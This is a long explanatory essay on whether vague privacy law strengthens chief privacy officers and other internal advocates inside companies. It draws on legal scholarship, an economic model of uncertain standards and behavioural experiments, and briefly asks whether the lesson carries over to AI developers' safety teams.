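# Chief privacy officers, vague regulation and the power of advocates inside companies

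## The office, the regulator and the claim

A chief privacy officer (CPO) is the senior manager responsible for how a company collects, uses and shares personal information about its customers and employees. American firms created most of these posts by choice. The European counterpart is the data protection officer (DPO), a post that the law often requires and protects. From 2008 onwards, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two professors at the University of California, Berkeley, conducted almost a hundred interviews with leading privacy officers, regulators and other specialists in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain. They found that privacy officers in the United States and Germany had the most power inside their firms and the largest part in company strategy. In *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar*, they called this startling because debates about privacy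 usually treat German law as among the strongest and American law as among the weakest.

France and Spain had written the same European directive into national law as Germany, yet French and Spanish privacy officers had less influence than German ones and worked mainly on formal compliance. The strictness of the law therefore cannot fully explain the difference. In *Privacy in Europe*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2013) pointed to the law's form, arguing that corporate practice in the United States and Germany had changed "because, rather than in spite, of regulatory ambiguity". A firm that cannot look up the answer needs someone with the judgment to work it out, and colleagues find that person hard to overrule. Active regulators and outside critics keep the firm from ignoring the question. On this account, detailed registration requirements left the expertise with the regulator and reduced privacy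 work inside the firm to paperwork.

### What privacy officers do

No general American statute defines what a CPO must do, so each company decides the officer's rank, staff and reporting line. The work usually includes writing company policy on personal data, training employees, reviewing new products before release and dealing with regulators. Much of it concerns questions that no statute answers. For example, a company that has collected its users' phone locations to give them driving directions may want to use the same data to sell advertising. The CPO has to judge whether users would feel cheated, how a regulator would interpret the company's earlier promises and how newspapers would cover the change. In an interview with the law professor Daniel Solove, Bamberger and Mulligan called the most effective officers "boundary-spanning", meaning that they deal with regulators, campaigners and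 their peers at other firms, and use what they learn to inform their own company's decisions.

Articles 37 to 39 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), known as the GDPR, define the DPO's job. Every public authority except a court acting as a court must appoint a DPO. So must any organisation whose core activities involve monitoring people regularly and systematically on a large scale, or processing sensitive data, such as health records, on a large scale. This rule covers a hospital but generally not a manufacturer that holds only its own payroll data. The DPO advises the organisation and its staff on their legal duties, monitors whether they comply, advises on written assessments of risky projects and acts as the regulator's point of contact. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the employer must provide the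 resources for this work and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it.

The employer may not instruct the officer on how to carry out these tasks either. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, reads this ban broadly. In *Data Protection Officer*, its guide for organisations, the Board says that an employer may not even tell the DPO to adopt a particular interpretation of the law. The Board adds that a DPO has no decision-making power beyond the listed tasks, and that the organisation remains responsible for complying. The officer also may not hold a second position that determines why and how the organisation uses personal data, which generally rules out the chief executive and the heads of IT and human resources. European law therefore protects the officer's job and access to management but keeps the officer out of decision-making.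 An American CPO ordinarily lacks the job protection, but can have whatever power the company grants, including the power to stop a product.

Either officer can be an internal advocate, meaning an employee whose job is to argue for a public value, such as privacy or safety, when it conflicts with the firm's commercial aims. But a CPO who spends their time finding legal justifications for decisions the sales department has already made is not an advocate in this sense.

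### Privacy law in the United States and Europe

American federal law protects personal information sector by sector. Separate statutes, enforced by different agencies, cover credit reports, health records and the data that banks hold. The results can look arbitrary. Bamberger and Mulligan cite the legal scholar Neil Richards, who observed that Facebook could disclose what music its users listened to and what news they read, but not which films they watched, because a separate law protects video records. European law applies the same principles to nearly all organisations that handle personal data. They must have a lawful ground for using the data, collect them for stated purposes, keep them secure and let people see and correct what is held about them. In each country a dedicated regulator, the data protection authority, supervises compliance. Until 2018 these principles came from a 1995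 directive that required member states to pass their own laws, which they did in different ways. France had built its system around licensing and registering databases, while Germany had avoided elaborate registration and required firms above a certain size to appoint an independent data protection officer (DPO).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, is largely responsible for the gaps between the American statutes. It relies mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" acts or practices in commerce but does not list forbidden uses of data. The FTC first applied this general power to personal information in the mid-1990s. The simplest case of deception is when a company breaks the promises in its own privacy policy. Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company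 to the agency's terms, usually for 20 years. Besides bringing lawsuits, the agency has exerted influence by holding public workshops, publishing reports and pressing industries to write codes of conduct.

Critics have long called American privacy regulation weak, incomplete and confusing. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, their earlier study of American firms, Bamberger and Mulligan accepted this as a largely accurate account of the written law, but disputed the inference that weak statutes meant weak practice. More statutes have passed since then, mostly in the states. There were nearly two dozen state privacy laws at the time of a 2026 congressional hearing on a federal standard (Law360, *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*). By September of that year, the experts Quinlan (2026) consulted for *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* saw little chance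 that Congress would pass a federal law before the end of the year.

Europe changed more abruptly when the GDPR replaced the 1995 directive on 25 May 2018. Because it is a regulation, it binds organisations directly in every member state, although it leaves national legislatures some room to add detail. The European Parliament and Council wrote in its preamble that the directive had failed to prevent fragmentation and legal uncertainty. They also abolished the general duty to notify regulators of data processing, saying it had cost money without always improving protection. They replaced it with a duty to assess the risks of the most dangerous projects before they start. The central obligation is open-ended. An organisation must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", given the risks and the nature of what it does, and must be able to show that it complies.

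The GDPR also requires organisations to report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (2016) gives the maximum fine as €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews all predate these rules, so their contrast between Germany and its neighbours describes a legal situation that no longer exists. If they are right about the causes of that contrast, French and Spanish privacy officers should have gained authority since 2018. It would still be hard to tell which change caused the gain, because the open-ended duties, the compulsory DPO and the larger fines all took effect on the same day.

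The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that member states had agreed a position on simplifying the Union's data protection, privacy and cyber-reporting rules. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and still have to negotiate the final text.

### Rules and standards

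Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule. Drivers know the limit in advance and can check the speedometer to see whether they are complying. A law that requires drivers to travel at a reasonable speed for the conditions is a standard. It covers fog, ice and children playing near the road, which a fixed limit does not, but drivers have to judge what is reasonable and learn only afterwards whether a court agrees.

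A haulage company subject to the speed limit can fit every lorry with a device that caps its speed, file the certificates and give the matter no more thought. Under the standard, it has to consider weather, loads, tyres and delivery schedules, so it has a reason to employ someone who knows how the police and the courts have treated earlier accidents. If that person warns that a schedule is too tight for winter roads, managers who overrule the warning take some risk themselves. This example illustrates Bamberger and Mulligan's argument, which depends on the police enforcing the standard. If nobody enforces it, the company can ignore it more comfortably than it could ignore a posted speed limit.

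The example also illustrates their critics' objection. The company might write a safe-driving policy, have every driver sign it, and leave the schedules unchanged. If a court then accepts the signed policy as evidence of reasonable care, the standard has produced paperwork, just as a checklist would have. This is usually called symbolic compliance, meaning policies, training and records that look like compliance with a law but don't advance its purpose.

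In privacy law, a vague mandate is a legal duty stated so broadly that a firm cannot know in advance exactly what will satisfy it. Section 5 of the FTC Act is the clearest case. A checklist regime sets detailed requirements that a firm can tick off, such as registrations and listed security measures. Neither term indicates how severe a law is, since a checklist can carry heavy fines and a vague mandate can go unenforced for decades. Most laws mix the two. The GDPR's duty to take appropriate measures, for example, is a broad standard, while its 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches is close to a rule.

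Germany fits the scheme less neatly than the United States. Penguin's *Privacy on the Ground* (2024), the publisher's page for the paperback of Bamberger and Mulligan's book, groups the two together as countries with "more ambiguous regulation". Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge that German law was more comprehensive and detailed than the FTC's mandate, but they count it as ambiguous because firms still had to interpret it, and because the German authorities mostly advised companies and could not issue binding regulations. This reading is defensible, but it makes vagueness a matter of degree and leaves room for a rival explanation. German firms had to appoint a DPO and could not easily remove one, so some of that officer's authority may have come from the statute that created the post rather than from ambiguity in the law.

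### The argument in five premises

The explanation of privacy offices could also serve as advice to legislators who want to strengthen the people inside a company who speak for the public. The advice would be to impose a broad duty, enforce it actively and let the company work out the details. Today it would most obviously apply to the safety teams that assess and reduce risks of severe harm at developers of the most capable AI models. The advice holds for them only if five things are true.

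1. **The legal threat was vague but real.** Firms could not tell in advance what would satisfy the regulator, and they had good reason to expect that a wrong guess would cost them something. A threat that firms could safely disregard would explain nothing about whom they hired.
2. **Vagueness made firms rely on internal experts.** A company facing an unclear duty has other options. It can pay an outside law firm, copy its competitors, buy a certificate or wait to see who gets caught.
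3. **Reliance gave those experts authority.** Executives may consult an officer on every product and overrule the officer on every product that matters. Authority means that the advice changes decisions, including some that the firm would have preferred to make differently.
4. **Their authority improved privacy.** The test is what happened to the people whose data the firm held. A larger budget, a seat near the board and a well-designed review process are means to that end, and a firm can have all of them while it collects as much as before.
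5. **AI safety teams are placed similarly enough for the lesson to carry over.** They would need to face a comparable legal threat and comparable outside pressure, and their employers would have to depend on their judgment in a comparable way. Bamberger and Mulligan could be entirely right about privacy and this could still be false.

The FTC's case files and the history of early privacy scandals bear mainly on the first premise. Theory, experiments, interviews and staff surveys bear on the second and third. Testing the fourth requires measurements of what companies did with personal data, because officers' own accounts of their influence cannot settle it. Evidence on the fifth comes from fieldwork among AI ethics staff and from the legal and commercial position of the safety teams.

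## Theories of how a vague legal threat affects insiders

A vague mandate can strengthen a privacy officer only if the company has some reason to take the mandate seriously. Calfee and Craswell (1985) worked out when an unclear law provides one in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the FTC's Bureau of Economics. They modelled a profit-seeking firm that must choose its behaviour before it knows what a court will require, and found that uncertainty can lead the firm to do either more or less than the law requires. The journal version, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, followed in 1986.

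### How much care an uncertain standard produces

One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to the fields beside the track. The railway can spend more on spark arresters or run fewer trains, but it learns only after a fire whether a court considers its precautions reasonable. Because it may never have to pay for the damage, it has less reason to spend money on prevention. But it also has a reason to spend more, because each extra precaution makes the court less likely to find it liable at all, and a railway that wins in court pays nothing, even for fires its trains caused. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

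Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, gives a numerical example of the two effects. A factory has a 1 percent risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of harm, and it can alter its operations to reduce that harm to $5 million. The alteration is worth $10,000 to society, which is 1 percent of the $1 million saved. If the factory has a 25 percent chance of having to pay for a leak whether or not it makes the alteration, the alteration saves it only $2,500, so it will often not make it. If the alteration also improves the factory's position in court and cuts the chance of having to pay from 25 to 10 percent, the factory saves $10,000, the same as the benefit to society. If the chance falls to 5 percent, the factory saves $12,500 and will make the alteration even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth to society. The incentive depends on how quickly the chance of punishment falls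 as the firm behaves better, so even a low chance can be a strong incentive if good behaviour makes it much lower.

A single expression captures this reasoning when the sanction is a fixed amount. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, wrote it in terms of the care that a firm takes. Let x be the amount of care, c(x) what that care costs, D the sanction, and P(x) the chance that the firm is liable after taking that much care. The firm chooses x to minimise its total expected cost:

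c(x) + D·P(x)

A little more care raises the first term by c′(x), the cost of the extra unit. It changes the second term by D·P′(x), which is negative because care makes liability less likely. Where the total is lowest, the two changes cancel out:

c′(x) = −D·P′(x)

The firm adds care until the last unit costs as much as it saves in expected sanctions. P(x) is the probability that the required standard turns out to be higher than x, so −P′(x) measures how likely the standard is to fall right at x. Extra care therefore saves little unless x is near where the firm thinks the standard might be. The solution to the equation is only the best choice among nearby levels of care, so the firm also has to compare it with taking no care at all and accepting the risk.

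Suppose that care costs 1 per unit, the sanction is 100, and the firm believes that the standard follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 50. If the firm were certain that the standard was 50, it would spend 50 and avoid the sanction, which is cheaper than spending nothing and paying 100. If the standard deviation is 5, the firm sees about a two-thirds chance that the standard lies between 45 and 55. Spending 50 now leaves an even chance of a sanction, so the expected cost is 100, the same as if the firm did nothing. Ten more units of care cut the chance of a sanction to about 2 percent, so the firm spends about 60.

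For any standard deviation σ small enough to give a solution, the equation yields

x = 50 + σ√(2 ln(D ÷ (σ√(2π))))

and the results are as follows.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the regulator acts on a violation | Best positive level of care | Total cost at that level | Total cost of doing nothing | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | 60.2 | 62.3 | 100 | 60.2 |
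| 20 | 100% | 73.5 | 85.5 | 99.4 | 73.5 |
| 40 | 100% | none | – | 89.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 58.3 | 60.7 | 50 | 0 |

The firm aims above 50 whenever the standard is uncertain, even though the standard is as likely to fall below 50 as above it. Falling just short costs the firm 100, while each unit of extra care costs it 1. Its margin of safety grows as the standard becomes vaguer. At a standard deviation of 20, the firm takes almost 50 percent more care than a clear rule would have required, and still has a 12 percent chance of a sanction.

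At a standard deviation of 40, the possible standards are so spread out that an extra unit of care, which costs 1, saves slightly less than 1 even in the middle of the distribution. The firm therefore does nothing and expects to pay 89.4, since there is about an 11 percent chance that the law requires nothing of it. Effort peaks at about 74, when the standard deviation is 24, and is still almost 73 at a standard deviation of 30. Just above 30, doing nothing becomes cheaper and effort drops abruptly to zero.

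Weak enforcement has the same effect on a standard that is only slightly vague. If the regulator acts on half of all violations, a firm that does nothing expects to pay 50. With a standard deviation of 5, the cheapest way of trying to comply costs 60.7, so the firm ignores the law. The firm would obey a clear rule set at 50 as long as the regulator acted on more than half of violations. For the firm to obey the vague standard, the regulator must act on about 61 percent of violations when the standard deviation is 5, and about 84 percent when it is 20. A vague mandate needs a more active regulator than a clear rule that requires the same amount of care on average. Bamberger and Mulligan's explanation of American privacy practice also depends on an active regulator.

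Moderate vagueness can raise effort, but extreme vagueness or weak enforcement eliminates it. The extent to which this applies to real firms depends on the kind of sanction. Calfee and Craswell proved that uncertainty can only reduce care when a court charges a firm only for the harm beyond what the law would have allowed. A firm that just misses the standard then pays almost nothing, so a margin of safety saves it very little. They also showed that when a firm must pay for all the harm, risk aversion strengthens the incentive to take too much care. Shareholders with many investments may not care about one company's fine, but an executive who could lose a job over a privacy scandal probably does.

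Firms may also differ in how strict they expect the standard to be. In *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) pointed out that people who do not know what counts as reasonable will sensibly estimate it from their own circumstances. Those for whom precautions are cheap expect a strict standard, and those for whom they are expensive expect a lenient one. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci regard this as a benefit, because it leads those who can take care cheaply to take more of it. It is less welcome in privacy, where a company that makes its money from personal data would tend to conclude that the law requires little of companies like itself, unless someone inside knew enough about the regulator to contradict that view.

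Economists have since tested the basic model in the laboratory. Because the model treats the firm as a single decision-maker, it cannot explain why any particular employee would gain from the firm's uncertainty, and testing total effort cannot remove this limitation.

### What clarity is worth to a firm

Part of the explanation is that somebody has to be paid to work out what a vague law means. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared the cost of settling a law's content before anyone acts, as a rule does, with the cost of settling it afterwards, as a standard does. With a speed limit, the authorities work out the right speed once, whereas under a standard of reasonable driving every haulage company may have to pay for advice. A rule tends to be cheaper overall when the same situation arises thousands of times, and a standard when situations are rare or differ greatly. On this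 view, a CPO's salary is partly a cost of interpreting the law that the legislature has passed on to the company.

A company may be glad to accept a burden in exchange for less legal uncertainty. Baker and Raskolnikov showed that when regulators concentrate on the worst violations, greater uncertainty about the standard always makes a firm worse off, whether or not it responds by taking more care. If the standard turns out much stricter than expected, the firm looks like a serious offender and becomes a target, but it gets no reward for exceeding a standard that turns out much more lenient. They cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton in which three quarters of 2,580 businesses said they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning.

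In the worked example, such guidance is valuable even without targeted enforcement. An adviser who reduced the firm's uncertainty from a standard deviation of 20 to one of 5, without changing the expected standard, would lower its total cost from 85.5 to 62.3, so the firm should be willing to pay up to 23 for the advice. The adviser would be valuable for showing the firm how much less care it could safely take, and the firm would reduce its care from 73.5 to 60.2.

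An internal advocate can have the opposite effect by changing what executives believe about enforcement. If they think the regulator acts on half of all violations, they will do nothing at a standard deviation of 5. A privacy officer who convinces them that it acts on every violation moves the company from zero to 60. Both advisers have influence because the law is vague, and an observer who saw only that the company had hired an expert and listened to the advice could not tell which kind of adviser it had.

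### Why managing uncertainty brings influence

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik proposed a general theory of who gains from such situations. An organisation depends on outsiders for things it cannot do without, such as money, customers and legal permission to operate. The people inside who can secure these things, or manage the uncertainty about them, gain influence over its decisions. Sociologists call this resource dependence. A company fighting lawsuits that could bankrupt it listens to its lawyers. If it settles the lawsuits and then finds that nobody wants its product, it will listen to its designers instead, although the lawyers are as competent as before.

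A privacy officer gains influence in this way only if the legal uncertainty threatens something executives care about and the officer is hard to replace. Weak enforcement removes the threat. A detailed checklist makes the officer easy to replace, because an outside law firm or a junior employee can complete the forms. Under a vague mandate, the officer is harder to replace because each new product raises a different question about what the law requires.

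Bamberger and Mulligan describe an officer who fits this theory well. In their account, expectations about privacy change over time, sometimes contradict one another and can be stricter or looser than the written law. The officer learns of these expectations from contacts outside the company, and the chief executive cannot easily check what the officer reports.

The theory does not imply that this influence extends to product decisions, or predict which way the officer will push. The influence comes from protecting the company against outsiders, so it lasts only as long as executives feel the company is protected. If an officer forces the company to abandon a profitable product, executives may soon seek advice from someone else.

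American employment law is a large-scale example of this mechanism. In the 1960s and 1970s Congress passed laws on discrimination, workplace safety and employee benefits. *The Strength of a Weak State* (Dobbin and Sutton, 1998) links these laws to the rise of human resources divisions in American organisations. The federal government lacked the administrative power to impose one simple system on employers, and its requirements were complex and often unclear. Employers responded by creating specialist offices for personnel, equal opportunity, safety and benefits. They would have had much less to do if the government had been able to run the system itself.

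The staff of these offices went beyond their original purpose and became a constituency inside the firm, pressing executives for more generous benefits, often successfully. Dobbin and Sutton found that managers gradually stopped using the law to justify the offices and began to describe them as good for business, under the new name of human resources management. An office with a business justification can survive a change of government or a lull in enforcement. But staff who rely on that justification accept that their work should be judged by what it does for the business, which is awkward when their job is to argue against a profitable decision.

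The precedent supports the claim that unclear law can create specialists and give them some power. It is weaker evidence that their power served the people the law was meant to protect. Employers' private benefits covered workers unequally and left many out, and equal opportunity offices could have grown whether the employees who brought complaints to them fared well or badly.

### Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity

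Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law who also worked at Berkeley, focused on those outcomes. In her book *Working Law* (2016), she asked why so much racial and sexual inequality remained in American workplaces fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. She answered that courts had come to accept employers' own procedures as evidence of compliance. She called this process legal endogeneity, because the content of the law ends up coming from inside the organisations it regulates. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman 2020) later applied the theory to privacy and sets out its stages.

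The process begins with an ambiguous law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate, but it does not define discrimination or tell courts how to recognise it. Personnel managers and company lawyers therefore have to explain the law to their employers. They frame it as a risk of litigation, which executives understand and these professionals know how to reduce. A company can do much to reduce that risk without reducing discrimination, although the two goals overlap.

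The professionals next create visible structures such as anti-discrimination policies, training courses, diversity offices, grievance procedures and careful records. They exchange ideas with colleagues at other organizations, so the same structures soon appear across an industry. Edelman called these structures symbolic, but did not mean that they are always empty. A written policy can be the first step towards changing how managers behave, but some policies are never enforced. Similarly, a diversity officer can have no power, and an internal review board can reject every claim it hears.

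In practice, companies then apply the law themselves through these structures. An employee who believes that a manager passed her over because she is a woman goes first to the diversity officer, who may ask for proof and refer her to an internal panel. The procedure resembles a court's but gives her few of a court's protections, and the people who decide what counts as discrimination work for the company she is complaining about. Some employees give up at this stage. If she does sue, her employer's lawyers can use the same procedure against her, and the case becomes an argument about whether the company had a proper process and whether she used it.

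In the last step of the sequence, judges came to defer to employers' policies and grievance procedures. In early cases they only mentioned that an employer had them. Later they treated these structures as relevant evidence, and eventually some of them accepted their mere existence as sufficient proof that the employer had not discriminated. The Supreme Court's decisions on sexual harassment gave the structures legal weight. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Court refused to hold that a grievance procedure automatically protects an employer, but suggested that a better procedure might have helped the bank's case. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), it created a formal defence. An employer could escape liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures it provided.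 Employers now had a strong legal reason to adopt the procedures that their own professionals had designed.

Waldman qualifies Edelman's account, which emphasises the vagueness of Title VII. *Meritor* and *Faragher* mattered because they gave employers a procedural way to avoid liability under a vague duty. Vagueness gave the professionals room to invent procedures, and the courts then rewarded employers for having them. By this reasoning, a vague mandate can become a set of checklists without any change in the statute, once regulators or judges indicate which documents they will accept.

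The economic model shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that, in the example with a standard deviation of 20, a signed policy costs 5 and reduces the chance of a sanction to 10 percent, however much care the firm takes. The firm then has no reason to take any care beyond the policy. Its expected total cost falls from 85.5 to 15, and its effort falls from 73.5 to the 5 it spends on the policy, even though the law is as vague and the fine as large as before.

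The persistence of inequality in Edelman's evidence does not by itself show that the procedures achieved nothing, because inequality at work has many causes, as Waldman acknowledges. Workplaces might have been more unequal without them. It is also easy to call a structure symbolic after it has failed. A fair test of the theory would compare similar organisations with and without a given structure, using a measure of equality that does not come from the organisations' own compliance records.

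### What the professionals do with their power

The two accounts reach different conclusions, but both rely on the claim that unclear laws get organisations' attention. When Bamberger and Mulligan argued that privacy practice had improved because of regulatory ambiguity, they cited a passage from a book that Edelman edited with Mark Suchman. According to the passage, "ambiguous mandates and uneven enforcement may actually heighten law's cognitive salience", as organisations struggle to work out what the law means and to agree on what counts as acceptable compliance. Edelman's theory relies on this claim because executives who ignored unclear laws would not have hired the professionals who designed the grievance procedures.

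Both sides therefore accept that vagueness gives professionals the power to say what the law means inside the firm, but they disagree about which way influence then flows. Bamberger and Mulligan's privacy officers bring the expectations of regulators and campaigners into the company and use them to change its decisions. Edelman's personnel managers and lawyers carry the company's concerns outwards, until judges adopt them. Either could happen under the same statute. Much would depend on whether anyone outside the firm examined how it treated people or only what it had written down, and on whether the professionals would lose their standing for giving unwelcome advice.

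Both sides of the disagreement use "managerialization" to mean that ordinary management absorbs a legal duty, but they judge it in opposite ways. Bamberger and Mulligan approve of it. They argue that a lawyer who reviews a product after the main design decisions can rarely have it redesigned, because the company has already spent too much on it. When privacy belongs to ordinary management, specialists join the design team at the beginning, the head of the business unit is personally responsible for the result, and privacy gets a share of the money and attention the company already devotes to managing risk. They also think this approach can deal with harms that no statute anticipated, because the company discusses what it will do with the data and not merely whether the customer ticked a consent box.

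Waldman uses the term "managerialization", which he takes from Edelman and the legal scholar Julie Cohen, for the point at which a legal duty loses its force. In his account, managers apply their usual values, such as efficiency and avoiding lawsuits, and a right that the legislature gave to the public becomes one business consideration among several. Bamberger and Mulligan had made a similar complaint about detailed rules, saying that they lead firms to treat the requirement as the goal and forget its purpose. Edelman's history suggests that firms can do this just as well with requirements they have written themselves.

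In the example of the company that wants to use its customers' phone locations to sell advertising, the product team completes a privacy assessment, a member of the privacy office attends the design meetings, and the head of the business unit signs the final assessment. Bamberger and Mulligan would call this managerialization, and so would Waldman. Deciding between their accounts would require knowing whether the company went on to sell the advertising, and whether it would have done so if nobody from the privacy office had attended the meetings.

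## Experiments and workplace data from outside privacy

Researchers can rarely assign privacy officers to some companies and not others, so the studies that come closest to isolating cause and effect are about other subjects. In some, researchers gave people either vague or specific instructions and recorded how they responded. In others, they used government records to follow industrial plants and offices over many years.

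### Unclear law as an excuse

Suppose a company is deciding whether to sell its customers' location data, and the fine for an illegal sale is $10 million. In one case, the law plainly forbids the sale, but the regulator catches only half of violators. In the other, the regulator catches everyone, but a court has an even chance of finding the sale legal. The expected fine is $5 million in both cases, so an economist would normally treat them as the same.

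Yuval Feldman, an Israeli law professor who has run many of the experiments in this field, tested this assumption with Doron Teichman in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (2009). They gave several hundred Israeli and American students different versions of a hypothetical scenario, keeping the expected sanction the same and changing only the source of the uncertainty. Students were less likely to comply when the law was unclear than when it was clear but poorly enforced. A plausible reason is that people can choose the convenient interpretation of an unclear law and still feel honest, but they know when they are breaking a clear one.

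If managers behave like these students, the formal model in the previous section is too favorable to vague laws, and a vague standard needs an even more active regulator than the model implied. The experiment did not test whether uncertainty also leads people to leave a margin of safety, because Feldman and Teichman held the expected sanction constant. They later applied the same comparison to contracts in *Are all contractual obligations created equal?* (2011), comparing ambiguous terms with lax enforcement, and negotiated contracts with standard forms. The expected cost of a breach was again identical throughout, and people's decisions still depended on more than the money.

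The students also decided alone, without expert advice. Their answers show what temptation a privacy officer's colleagues may feel, but not whether the officer would talk them out of acting on it.

Uncertainty can also weaken the temptation to exploit a law. In *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty*, Feldman and Lifshitz (2011) asked a representative panel of Israelis how they would take on workers under different legal regimes. Employers can avoid the duties they would owe to employees by hiring people as independent contractors, and the experiment varied how certain it was that this would bring the legal benefits. Uncertain benefits had less influence on what respondents said they would do, whether the law was ambiguous or the researchers supplied probabilities. The effect was larger among people with weak or moderate preferences than among those with strong ones.

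By the same logic, a company may be less inclined to redesign a product around a privacy exemption if it cannot be sure that the exemption applies. But when Feldman and Lifshitz asked respondents how other people would behave, uncertain benefits did make a difference. People may be better at seeing opportunism in others, in which case their answers about themselves understate how much a possible legal advantage would sway them. Large companies, unlike the ordinary Israelis surveyed, also employ lawyers and tax advisers to look for such advantages.

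### What other people are doing

In earlier experiments, Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, found that vague standards and specific rules had similar effects on compliance when participants knew nothing about how others behaved. The effects differed once participants had information about social norms, and a norm of breaking the law had a much greater effect than a norm of obeying it. A second study found a similar relationship between legal ambiguity and self-interest.

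Later experiments with real money were less favourable to vagueness. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, recruited 3,226 American workers through the online research platform Prolific. Ambiguity substantially reduced compliance with a rule, as did watching someone else bend or break it. Watching someone obey the rule did not raise compliance. Feldman and Harel had found that self-interest brings out the effect of ambiguity, which helps reconcile the two studies, because Molleman and colleagues made self-interest part of the task from the start.

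Ambiguity and a bad example together reduced compliance about as much as either did alone. Molleman and colleagues took this to mean that many people comply until they get an opportunity to break the rule in their own favour, and that a second opportunity makes little difference. Their further experiments suggested that weaker social norms were the cause. Participants disapproved less of bending a rule when it was ambiguous, and they expected more violations after seeing one.

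This matters for the account of privacy officers as people who learn from their peers at other firms. Those peers can pass on good practice, but they also pass on news of competitors who ignored the law and went unpunished. If companies resemble the participants in these experiments, news of unpunished violations will influence them more than good practice will. An officer may therefore need public punishments of competitors more than examples of their good conduct. But the participants were online workers, and companies may respond differently. A chief executive who fears a scandal, for example, may take a competitor's violation as a warning.

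### Vague instructions and the quality of work

An experiment can test Bamberger and Mulligan's complaint that checklists make firms stop thinking only if it measures the quality of people's work separately from their compliance.

In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) asked participants to edit a document. The experiment had eight conditions, which varied whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether they mentioned good faith, and whether the work was subject to review. Editing suited the experiment because people could do it at several levels. For instance, an editor told to correct the spelling can do only that, or can also untangle a sentence that nobody would understand.

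The researchers expected detailed instructions to improve compliance but damage performance and trust when combined with monitoring. They expected such instructions to work better with an appeal to good faith, because people would know what was wanted and feel committed to it. In their summary, they emphasise that participants who received specific instructions performed better than those who received a vague standard. Detailed instructions therefore did not stop people from thinking, at least in this task.

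Boussalis and colleagues limited this conclusion to situations in which people need information and guidance. Such situations are common in privacy law. A small company with no specialist may protect its customers better if the regulator tells it to encrypt laptops and delete old accounts. Staff at a large technology company often understand a new product better than the regulator does, and would learn little from a list of rules written before the product existed. The experiment is therefore evidence against vague duties for firms that lack expertise, but weaker evidence about the large firms whose privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed.

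The editors also had little to gain by reading their instructions uncharitably. In *Behavioral Equity*, Feldman and Smith (2013) discuss a traditional argument that ambiguous legal standards stop opportunists from exploiting the loopholes in specific rules. A fair test of that argument would need participants who profit from finding loopholes and an enforcer willing to punish them for it, since otherwise an opportunist can exploit an ambiguous standard as easily as a precise one.

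### Promises to obey the law

Evidence from real companies is stronger on enforcement. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a policy of waiving or reducing penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. One objection is that a company could promise to police itself, receive the leniency and not change its behavior.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies kept their promises to regulate themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly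 less likely to keep their word.

A company can respond differently to surveillance and to threats. Regular inspections make it likely that someone will notice a broken promise. An explicit threat gives the company a reason to make a promise it does not believe in, because the promise may be enough to end the threat. Short and Toffel interpret their results as evidence that regulators can strengthen or undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. Selection could also explain part of the pattern. Regulators presumably threaten facilities that have given them cause for concern, and those facilities might have broken their promises anyway.

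Either way, the finding concerns whether companies kept a voluntary commitment, so it does not show that threats make companies pollute more. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence. For privacy, the finding suggests that a policy written by a company under close and continuing supervision deserves more trust than one written to settle an investigation. It also suggests that an internal advocate will have the hardest time at companies with the worst records, where the public most needs one.

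The study supports only part of the argument about vagueness. The Clean Air Act regulates many facilities through detailed limits and permits, so the surveillance that helped was often carried out under fairly specific law. Researchers also cannot tell from facility records who inside the plant made sure that managers kept the promise. It could have been an environmental officer with real authority, or a plant manager who worried about the next inspection and consulted no one.

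### Putting someone in charge

A study of diversity programmes comes closest to addressing whether an internal advocate achieves anything. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) surveyed 708 private American workplaces about their employment practices since 1971. They matched the answers to the counts of workers by sex, race and type of job that employers must file with the federal government. This comes close to a fair test of Edelman's theory, because they could see whether the share of white women, black women and black men in management rose after an employer adopted a particular measure.

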